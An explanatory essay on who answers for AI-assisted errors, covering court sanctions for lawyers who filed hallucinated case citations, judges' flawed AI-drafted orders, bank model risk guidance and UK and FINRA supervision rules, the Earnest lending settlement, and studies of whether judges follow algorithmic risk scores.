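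An opponent can ask the judge for sanctions under Rule 11, but must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw the document. The judge can also act alone, by ordering the lawyer to "show cause", or explain why he shouldn't be sanctioned. The sanction can be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. The lawyer's firm is jointly responsible unless the circumstances are exceptional. The judge can't fine a client for the lawyer's baseless legal argument, but can impose other penalties on the client.

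Courts also have inherent powers because they couldn't function without them. A judge can use these powers to fine a lawyer, remove the lawyer from the case or end the case, but normally has to find bad faith first.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, applied its model conduct rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The opinion is advisory, and each state disciplines lawyers under its own rules. The ABA says that competence doesn't require lawyers to become AI experts, but they must reasonably understand what their tool can and can't do. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task, which leaves some leeway for work such as a first summary of a long contract. For court filings, the ABA expects lawyers to review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

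Managers of a law firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that junior lawyers and other staff follow them. A partner could therefore breach the duty of supervision because of a brief that somebody else drafted and signed.

English courts reach a similar result through the duties that lawyers owe to the court. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges heard two cases together. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and lied about it, and that either could amount to contempt of court. They referred her to her regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision.

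In the other case, 18 of 45 cited authorities didn't exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The solicitor hadn't known the authorities were false, so he wasn't in contempt, but the judges referred him to his regulator too. They also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures against such errors, and warned that the court would examine at future hearings whether they had.

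### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In June 2025, the lawyer for Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a New York trademark case, filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026) that a co-defendant's lawyer noticed the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. He instead asked that lawyer to check his new draft. The co-defendant's lawyer refused and told the judge.

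Failla ordered Affable's lawyer to show cause. The lawyer's response attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 decision about fake citations, but the quotation came from a law firm's online article on the risks of ChatGPT and does not appear in the decision. Two weeks before the hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, although he had cited the real case correctly in an earlier letter.

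At the hearing he said he had found cases for the first brief through Google, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research tool vLex, the citation checker Paxton AI, and AI once more. He suggested that the software had introduced the errors at some point, and admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He could have used Westlaw or Lexis, the main legal databases, at a bar association library, but said he hadn't had time to go.

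Failla didn't believe that the checking had caused the errors. She found that AI had generated the false citations and that the lawyer had never verified them. She added that even if his account were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by citing cases he hadn't read. An automated check might flag a suspicious citation, but a lawyer who relies on it alone still doesn't know whether the case exists or what it held.

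She could not have imposed the sanctions for carelessness alone. Courts in her circuit must find subjective bad faith before they sanction a lawyer under their inherent powers or, on their own initiative, under Rule 11. A judge who acts on her own initiative may make the accusation, find the facts and set the penalty, and the lawyer doesn't get the 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing that an opponent's motion would allow. The higher standard is also meant to let lawyers argue hard for their clients without fearing punishment for every mistake.

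Failla found that he either knew his method would produce false citations or was aware of a high probability that it would and avoided finding out. That was enough for bad faith, without proof that he knew a particular case was fake. The warnings made his awareness easier to infer for the second and third filings, but she found that he already knew of the risk when he wrote the first.

The judge decided to end the case after finding that five factors counted against the lawyer: his bad faith, the harm to others, the pattern of misconduct, his failure to correct it and the likelihood that he would do it again. She struck out Affable's motion and entered default judgment, so the company lost without a ruling on its defence. She left the amount of damages for later.

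In October 2026, Failla ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that the request was for $43,086.59, and that she cut the fees by ten percent, largely because he practised alone and had limited means. *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the money went to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Awards like this give opponents a reason to check each other's citations, although the false brief is already before the judge by the time they do.

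### "Read and verified"

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, described a lawyer's duty to check citations without mentioning technology. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John Bush (2026) adopted a California court's statement that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Two lawyers had filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in appeals over a city fireworks show. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the judges never expressly found that AI was responsible. They didn't need to, because the lawyers would have been at fault whether software or a person had invented the cases.

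The standard requires a lawyer to check both that a cited case exists and that it supports the point it is cited for. One citation in *Whiting* led to a real Supreme Court decision, but the case concerned bankruptcy and had nothing to do with the lawyers' point about deadlines. Someone who checked only that the case existed would have missed the problem. The lawyer with fourteen citations therefore has to compare each opinion with the sentence it is supposed to support.

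The judges had asked the two lawyers who wrote the briefs whether they used AI and how they checked the citations. The lawyers refused to answer and called the order void, arguing that the questions intruded on confidential legal work. Bush held that asking how somebody checked a brief doesn't reveal legal advice or drafts. The judges fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered the two together to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. They relied partly on their inherent powers because the rule on frivolous appeals allows fees and costs but not fines. They inferred bad faith from the lawyers' attempt to win with invented law and their refusal to explain it.

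Other judges have punished negligence alone. In Pennsylvania, Judge Kai Scott asked only whether a lawyer should have known his citations were wrong, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026). The duty to check is much the same everywhere, but the state of mind a judge must find before punishing a breach depends on the court, the rule and who started the proceedings.

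### When several lawyers handle one brief

A brief may pass through a junior who drafts it, a partner who runs the case and, if the lead lawyer comes from another state, a local lawyer who also signs. In Illinois, the firm Goldberg Segalla cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a state supreme court decision that doesn't exist, while defending the Chicago Housing Authority in a lead-paint case. According to HeplerBroom's *Fake Law, Real Trouble*, the lawyer who added the citation didn't check it because she hadn't thought ChatGPT could invent a case. Goldberg Segalla had published the article on ChatGPT's risks that Affable's lawyer passed off as a quotation from *Mata*.

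In December 2025, Judge Thomas Cushing ordered a different lawyer, who had signed the motion, to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500, as ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports. The firm said that many lawyers had helped prepare the brief and that one of them had failed to verify the citation, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. That explanation doesn't establish whether each of them assumed a colleague had checked it.

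In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed two filings that contained false citations. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes what each had done. The lead lawyer used ChatGPT during a personal crisis, meant to check the cases and never did. His partners didn't read the filing. An associate read it and made some changes, but nobody had assigned him to check the citations. The local lawyer looked it over briefly and relied on the lead lawyer. Judge Julie Robinson held that all five had broken Rule 11 and sanctioned four of them. The lead lawyer paid the largest fine, $5,000, and lost his permission to appear in that court.

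Courts disagree about how severely to treat the local lawyer in this chain. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the local lawyer had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge held him to the same duty as the others but didn't punish him.

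A judge in Mississippi sanctioned a local lawyer who had a similar claim to leniency. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) reproduces Judge Sharion Aycock's findings. The lawyer didn't use AI or know that her out-of-state colleague had. She discussed the substance of his drafts with him but never checked the citations. After the problem emerged, she reviewed all their filings and reported herself to the state bar. Aycock found her careless rather than dishonest, but sanctioned her because the court's local rules make the resident lawyer responsible for the conduct of the case.

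The Delaware lawyer may have deserved more sympathy because he had so little time. But he could have refused to sign until he had checked the brief, or asked the court for an extension. If receiving a draft late regularly excused local lawyers, lead lawyers would have less reason to send drafts early.

Judges also consider what lawyers do after learning of an error. In another Delaware case, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (August 2026), a lawyer edited an AI draft by jumping between sections and missed a page that argued for the wrong interpretation of a patent. He told the other side, and the parties then told Judge Choe-Groves. She declined to sanction him, noting his candour and the absence of invented cases, although his opponents had spent time answering an argument he never meant to make.

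### Errors in judges' own orders

Rule 11 doesn't apply to judges. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that lawyers in the cases had pointed out. Both explained themselves that October in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion that misreported the outcomes of cases and quoted passages that weren't in them. He wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, and that the draft was released by mistake before the usual review. The intern's use of ChatGPT broke a chambers policy that Neals had communicated only verbally, and he replaced it with a written one.

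Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in public schools with an order that named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law. He wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft it, and that an early version had reached the public docket without the normal checks. He now requires a second clerk to review each draft and wants copies of the cited cases attached to the final version.

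Both judges say that a junior person used the tool and that the review that should have followed didn't take place. No published investigation has tested their explanations, which don't show how an order could be issued in a judge's name before the judge had finished reviewing it. A ban on ChatGPT wouldn't solve that problem, since an unreviewed draft can contain errors whoever wrote it. Wingate's measure of attaching printed copies of the cited cases comes closer to addressing it, because a clerk can't print a case that doesn't exist.

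The federal judiciary's interim guidance, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also calls for independent verification of AI output and holds users accountable for work they do with AI. In February 2026, the judiciary's ethics committee issued *Guidance for Ethical Use of AI in the Judiciary*. Choe-Groves quotes an appeals court that cited the document's section on accountability, accuracy and verification. That section relies on the interim guidance.

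In a judge's chambers, it is hard to separate assisting with a decision from making it. Clerks have long drafted opinions, and a judge may adopt someone else's words and still make the decision. But if a clerk asks a model which side has the better argument and builds the draft around the answer, the model has influenced the result before the judge reads anything. Checking the citations wouldn't reveal this influence, so the judge would have to consider the parties' arguments independently of the draft.

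A court may fine a lawyer who files false citations, but judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings. The remedies for a judge's error are correction, appeal or a misconduct complaint. In these two cases, lawyers had to tell the judge deciding their dispute that his order was wrong, which some lawyers would hesitate to do.

### The client and the firm

The default judgment against Affable followed an old principle that a party is bound by what its chosen lawyer does. The principle protects opponents, who would otherwise suffer the delay whenever the other side's lawyer misbehaved. But a client usually has no way to check legal citations and often hires a lawyer for that reason. Failla's findings attribute the misconduct to the lawyer and none of it to Affable. In *Whiting*, by contrast, the judges chose not to sanction the client because they had no evidence that he took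 part.

Failla wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions, but she didn't explain why it wouldn't have been enough to remove the lawyer and give Affable a short deadline to hire another. Courts have disqualified lawyers for fake citations before, and doing so here would have removed the person likely to repeat the misconduct. The approach in *Whiting* seems fairer to the client, unless the client knew about the false citations or encouraged them.

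The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that the client, Affable, could presumably sue for malpractice. To recover the value of the lost case, Affable would normally have to prove that it would have done better with a competent lawyer. Even then, it might struggle to collect, since Judge Failla had already reduced the fee award because of the lawyer's limited means. Insurance could help if he had a policy that covered bad-faith conduct.

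Clients may not learn that their lawyer has misused AI. In an Alabama case, Judge Anna Manasco found that a lawyer had falsely claimed to have kept his clients informed about his AI misuse and the risk to their case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) also quotes her criticism of his former firm, which paid for AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it but apparently had few controls.

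Sanctions on the signer are easier to justify as deterrence, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Bush considered smaller fines inadequate because similar cases kept arriving. But that doesn't prove the fines failed to deter, since far more lawyers now use AI and nobody knows how many would have skipped their checks without the threat of a fine. Scott's case is more discouraging because the lawyer, who had already been sanctioned for made-up cases and had paid more than $73,000 in sanctions to date, cited another one.

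The size of a typical fine may be part of the reason. If checking fourteen citations takes four hours, it uses $2,300 of a lawyer's time at $575 an hour, the rate Failla accepted for the fee award. *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* (Konnath, 2026) reports that an Indiana judge cut a proposed $7,500 sanction to $2,000 in May 2026. A lawyer on a fixed fee who thought only about money might skip the check, especially since he pays nothing if nobody notices. The prospect of publicity, a disciplinary referral and paying the other side's fees makes skipping the check riskier, but he may not think about that an hour before a midnight deadline.

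A fine on the signer also does little to change who checks the next brief. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a senior New York lawyer hadn't read the cases cited in a memorandum by a new lawyer she supervised when she asked local counsel to sign and file it. She then fired the new lawyer. The court noted that she hadn't explained why she didn't treat the mistake as a lesson instead. Both signers issued new AI policies, which is some evidence of change. But a policy alone is weak protection, since the Mississippi local lawyer's firm had one and she still didn't open the cases.

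Joint liability gives partners a financial reason to organise the checking. In *Leiske v. Kidd* (2026), a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger in Delaware had blamed a paralegal's review for false citations. Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that he couldn't delegate his duty to a paralegal or to AI. She ordered him to state who had entered the prompts, what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had checked the cited text. The firm had to describe its AI rules, how it had communicated them and what safeguards it had or planned.

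In November 2026, apparently in the same case, a Delaware vice chancellor fined the lawyer $2,500 but didn't penalise the firm (Krebs, 2026, *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned*). A fine that small will hardly affect a large firm. Having to explain its procedures to a judge under oath may do more to change them, particularly if the judge asks who was supposed to open each cited case.

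## Who answers for AI-assisted decisions in finance

When the hypothetical bank refuses a loan to the applicant who scored 590, US credit law holds the bank responsible. Unlike a judge who finds a fabricated citation and can start with the lawyer who signed the brief, the applicant has no signature to go by and may never learn which officer issued the refusal. Other people also contributed to it, and who is at fault depends on what went wrong.

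### Six parties to one refusal

If a bank buys its scoring model from a vendor, the model's owner is the manager whose department uses it, and the validator is the specialist who tests it.

| Party | Part in the refusal | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Reads the file and decides | Overlooks a note in the file that the unpaid phone bill is someone else's |
| Model's owner | Decides what the model is for and watches how staff use it | Uses a model built for credit cards to judge home loans |
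| Validator | Tests the model before and during use | Never tests how the model handles applicants with common names |
| Senior management | Sets the cut-off, staffing and targets | Gives officers forty seconds per file |
| Vendor | Builds and updates the model | Changes the model without telling the bank |
| The bank | Grants or refuses the credit | Answers to the applicant for the refusal, whichever employee was careless |

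The vendor, the validator and the officer can all contribute to one mistake. The vendor's software might match unpaid bills to people by name alone, and so put a stranger's phone bill in someone's file. The validator might miss this flaw, and the officer might have no time to open the file. The officer's failure to notice the bill doesn't excuse the validator, who could have prevented the same error in thousands of other files.

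The employees mostly answer to the bank, which can retrain, demote or dismiss them.

### Why buying a model doesn't transfer liability

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, places its duties on the creditor. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines a creditor as someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, including setting the terms. A bank that rejects applicants based on a purchased score still fits that definition. If the scoring model unlawfully disadvantages applicants because of their race, or the bank gives inaccurate reasons for a refusal, an affected applicant can bring an individual lawsuit against the bank for actual losses, up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and legal fees.

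The vendor's secrecy about the formula doesn't excuse the bank. The bank chose the vendor and the cut-off, while the applicant has no contract with the vendor and may not know it exists. If buying a model transferred liability, any lender could escape discrimination law by buying one. Regulation B excuses some inadvertent errors, such as a computer malfunction that garbles a notice, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them, but it doesn't excuse discrimination.

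Vendors can have duties of their own. If the vendor is a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to follow reasonable procedures to keep its reports accurate, so the applicant may have a separate claim over the phone bill. The Act also requires the lender to tell her that the bureau did not make the decision. Under EU law, by contrast, producing a score can itself be the decision, as the SCHUFA judgment held.

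A vendor that regularly takes part in deciding who gets credit might also count as a creditor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case that tests a similar theory, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a software vendor could face discrimination claims as the agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The ruling only let the case proceed, and credit law uses different definitions.

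The bank can also negotiate a contract that requires the vendor to reimburse it for losses, but the applicant can still sue the bank.

### SR 26-2 and the bank's own checks

A bank that answers for a purchased model needs to know whether it works. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, revised their guidance on model risk management. The term refers to a bank's procedures for testing, approving and monitoring the models it uses. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 from 2011 and was issued with a covering letter titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

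Banks are supposed to put the most effort into their most material models. Materiality depends on exposure (how much of the bank's business relies on the model's output) and purpose (what the bank uses the output for). A model that scores every personal-loan application is probably material on both grounds, while one used to choose who receives a brochure probably isn't. Banks also consider a model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity and the number of assumptions behind it. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* adds that even a sound and accurate model can be high-risk if people misuse it.

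The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, while SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences generally. A bank that looked only at its own finances could see refusing a good borrower as a small error that cost it $1,000 in profit, even if she lost a house as a result. Credit law protects the borrower's interests more directly than model risk management does.

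A bank normally has a model validated before first using it. The validator examines whether the design makes sense and compares the model's predictions with real outcomes. The bank then monitors the model's performance as conditions change. In lending, the comparison covers only loans the bank granted. If borrowers who scored 625 default much less often than the model predicted, the cut-off of 620 may be too high, but this is only indirect evidence about applicants who scored 590.

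Validation achieves little if nobody acts on it, so the guidance also calls for effective challenge, which is critical analysis of a model by experts with the skill, independence and standing to get it changed. A validator may understand the name-matching flaw and report it to a head of lending whose bonus depends on launching the model that month. The validator has the skill, but can't provide effective challenge without being able to delay the launch or take the problem to someone who can.

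SR 11-7 said that the people who validate a model should generally have no stake in it. SR 26-2 still calls for independence in effective challenge, but says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. This flexibility helps small banks, but it also makes it easier for a bank to let colleagues review each other's models and describe those reviews as rigorous.

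Under SR 26-2, sound governance means identifying the individuals responsible for development, validation and monitoring, and dealing with conflicts of interest between them. Internal audit checks whether this process works instead of repeating the tests. SR 11-7 placed the board and senior management at the top of the governance structure, but SR 26-2 mentions neither. A bank could therefore name a developer, a validator and a monitor for its loan model without naming an executive who answers for it.

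The guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data or methods, but it still expects banks to understand how a vendor's model works and to monitor its results. Even without the formula, a bank can learn a lot by testing the model, for example by submitting the same test file with and without an unpaid phone bill and comparing the scores.

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models may need it too. Examiners won't criticize a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. So a validator who wants to delay a launch can't tell her boss that skipping validation would in itself draw criticism.

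The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving each bank to decide on suitable controls under its general risk management. The OCC's bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on these systems and rescinded a 1997 bulletin specific to credit scoring. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that by October the three agencies were asking banks how they limit and audit AI agents and whether people remain involved in key decisions. The OCC's November framework covers some of what the guidance leaves out.

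### Named managers and designated supervisors

The UK places responsibility first on senior executives. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in specified senior roles at banks and other financial firms need regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. Senior managers can delegate work, but they must take reasonable steps to choose a suitable person and check that the work gets done.

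To hold the manager personally liable for a bad outcome, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. For the loan model, the regulator might ask whether the head of lending read the validation report, what she did about its warnings, and whether she knew how long officers spent on each file.

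A case that involved no AI shows how this can apply to vendors. In 2018, TSB moved to a new IT platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly supervised the platform's supplier. The bank was also held responsible and paid a separate, much larger fine.

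It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps for AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* reports that the committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers. In October, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice that cover AI from outside suppliers and tools that staff use to support decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

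The FCA's examples create no new rules. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, they include senior managers seeking expert help to understand AI risks in their areas, and firms treating human oversight as more than a formality. The FCA also found firms that had introduced AI before deciding who was in charge of it, so staff had no one to take problems to. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks firms can learn little from the findings about what the regulator expects. Managers have some reason to complain, because they can't easily judge beforehand how much checking would protect them.

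The comparable rules for US brokers come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator. They don't apply to bank loan officers. FINRA Rule 3110 requires each brokerage firm to have a supervisory system and written procedures reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The firm must assign every registered broker to a supervisor and put a qualified person in charge of each type of business, but final responsibility stays with the firm.

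If a broker uses a language model to draft an email recommending a fund, the firm must supervise that email like any other. FINRA told firms in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI, including tools from vendors. Under the supplementary material to FINRA Rule 3110, "merely opening" a message is not sufficient review. SR 26-2 has no equivalent provision for a loan officer who only opens a file and clicks "confirm".

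The UK regime focuses on the executive who can change the system, while FINRA's rule focuses more on the people who supervise daily work. The UK approach works better when the loan model is faulty, because a branch supervisor can't rewrite the model. FINRA's approach may work better for a misleading email, which a supervisor can stop before the client relies on it.

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, is as critical of the human underwriters who assess loan applications as it is of AI. The office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents the case mainly as one about AI. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

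Earnest's models recommended whether to approve an applicant and at what interest rate. Its written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception. In practice, according to the Attorney General, individual underwriters could override the models until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so and no practice of recording overrides. They had a five-page appendix of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results.

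The automated decisions had problems too. Until September 2017, one model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. Separate "knockout rules" automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, without considering whether they could repay.

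Earnest also designed a later model partly to replicate its underwriters' earlier decisions, which the Attorney General called arbitrary. A human reviewer is a poor check on such a model. If it reproduces the underwriters' preference for certain careers, their agreement with it shows only that they still have that preference.

The settlement requires Earnest to run annual fair-lending tests on its underwriting models, keep an inventory of the models and their training data, and appoint an oversight team chair who is responsible for this work. Earnest must also test its knockout rules separately and name a steward for them. The knockout-rule requirements fill a possible gap in SR 26-2, whose definition of a model excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

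Earnest must train its underwriters, assess their decisions every year, control overrides and document each decision. It can keep human judgment, but it can't treat a person's involvement as proof that a decision was fair. The company pays for its past practices. The settlement penalises no individual and releases Earnest's employees and officers from the Attorney General's civil claims over this conduct, but it gives the chair and the steward defined duties for the future.

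One state's settlement doesn't bind other lenders, but it may matter more than its size suggests. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules that harm one group more than others, so states may have to bring more of those cases themselves.

### The "black box" defence

A bank might argue that nobody could have understood why its model refused an applicant, so nobody was at fault. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2021) proposes removing this "black box" defence by making senior managers personally responsible for AI.

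Buckley and colleagues argue that outside supervision is weak because regulators know less than firms about how a system works, its behaviour can change with its data, and several AI systems may interact in unexpected ways. A manager inside the firm is better placed to discover these problems. The paper therefore proposes extending regimes like the UK's to cover AI explicitly, and requiring managers to investigate a system before buying it and be able to explain its functions, limits and risks. Under this proposal, a manager who approved a model that nobody could explain would fail in that duty and could not use the model's obscurity as an excuse.

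Buckley and colleagues give anecdotal evidence that this pressure is necessary. They have seen senior finance professionals, including some at major Australian banks, accept assurances from AI developers that they wouldn't accept from other suppliers. A head of lending who could lose her career over an AI model would probably ask harder questions. But they don't test whether personal responsibility has improved any firm's AI, and they acknowledge that it could drive good managers away from AI projects or make executives less watchful of their colleagues' areas. They suggest combining individual duties with some collective ones.

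*Regulating AI in Finance*, a shorter statement by Zetzsche, Arner and the same two colleagues, says that managers remain responsible if their AI misbehaves, but also that due diligence and explainability are central to a manager's personal defence. These positions are hard to reconcile fully, because a manager can then escape blame for a harmful model by showing that she took reasonable steps to understand it. Managers can't use "nobody could have known" as an excuse for not trying to find out, but the argument doesn't guarantee that an individual will answer for every harm. This is one reason to keep the bank liable as well.

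### When blaming the reviewer is fair

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this focus obscured the poor control-room design and the managers' decision to keep running a plant with known problems.

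The case for personal responsibility survives Elish's concern because Buckley and colleagues would hold senior managers responsible rather than operators. A head of lending can refuse to use a vendor's model even if she doesn't understand it, but a loan officer usually can't. However, a manager who fears punishment may require an officer to approve every loan denial, then cite those approvals as evidence that she took reasonable steps. Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so her work can't show how often this happens in lending. In a similar situation alleged at Earnest, when a model failed to generate a reason for declining an applicant, an employee had to work out the reason without being able to see why the model had declined the application.

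Before anyone blames the officer for the 590 refusal, they should check what she could have done about it. She needed the authority to grant the loan or have the applicant rescored, without being penalized for disagreeing with the software. Earnest's overrides show that such authority should come with rules on when to use it. She also needed the original file, the main factors behind the score and the model's known weaknesses.

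If a proper review takes 15 minutes, an officer can complete 32 in an eight-hour day without breaks. If her manager assigns her 60 files that day, at least 28 will get less than a proper review, and the manager should answer for what she misses as a result. FINRA applies similar reasoning to chief compliance officers. In a 2022 notice, it listed insufficient staff, budget or training among the reasons not to charge one with poor supervision.

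An officer who had the authority, information and time to review a file, but clicked "confirm" after four seconds, deserves blame. An officer who was short of time and certified that she had reviewed files she never opened is harder to judge. She misled the bank, but how much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have safely reported that she lacked time. The Earnest settlement requires a way for anyone at the company to raise concerns about algorithmic bias without repercussions. A bank could give the same protection to officers who report that they have too many files to read.

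## Do judges and lenders follow risk scores too readily?

Judges often override the risk scores they receive, and the scores have changed bail and sentencing less than supporters hoped or critics feared. The loan officer who clicks "confirm" after four seconds may therefore not be typical. But frequent overrides are not necessarily good decisions. In one study of bail judges, most judges made overrides that were no better than random.

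Most of the evidence comes from US criminal courts, where a score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Researchers can later check at least some of those predictions, which they can't do for the quality of a legal argument.

### Whether judges follow the score

A judge who agrees with a score might have made the same decision without it. To measure the score's effect, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in which judges saw a score in some cases but not in others. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates defendants on nine factors. In their review of the research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time. But seeing it made little difference to how often they made mistakes, whether by being lenient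 with people who reoffended or strict with people who didn't.

The trial could have missed a small effect. With two equal groups and a reoffending rate near 30 percent, a trial of this size would usually detect a difference of six percentage points but would usually miss a three-point difference.

Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, so individual sentences changed even though the average effect was small. The judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

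Kentucky's experience suggests that an explicit recommendation can matter more than the score it is based on. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* reports that the state's tool gave defendants up to 24 points, with 0 to 5 counting as low risk and 14 or more as high. Judges already saw these scores. In June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants below a cut-off, according to the summary in *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous newsletter, 2023).

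Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used that change to isolate the effect of the recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 40 of 100 such cases, the recommendation would raise that number to between 52 and 56. The estimate isn't entirely settled, since Albright's 2024 draft reported 50 percent.

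Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can say that the official tool advised release. A study of judicial elections, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, fits this explanation. Just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to their usual rate soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants barely changed.

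The loan officer has a similar incentive to follow a recommendation to refuse. If she overrides it and the applicant defaults, the bad loan is attributed to her, whereas nobody finds out if she refuses someone who would have repaid.

Older studies suggest larger effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. They call this reduction small, though it would lower an incarceration rate of 40 percent to about 30 percent. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the randomised trial deserves more weight, even though there is only one.

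### Whether overrides improve accuracy

Judges' mistakes are easier to see when they release a defendant than when they detain one. The court knows if a released defendant fails to return to court, but it never learns whether a detained defendant would have returned.

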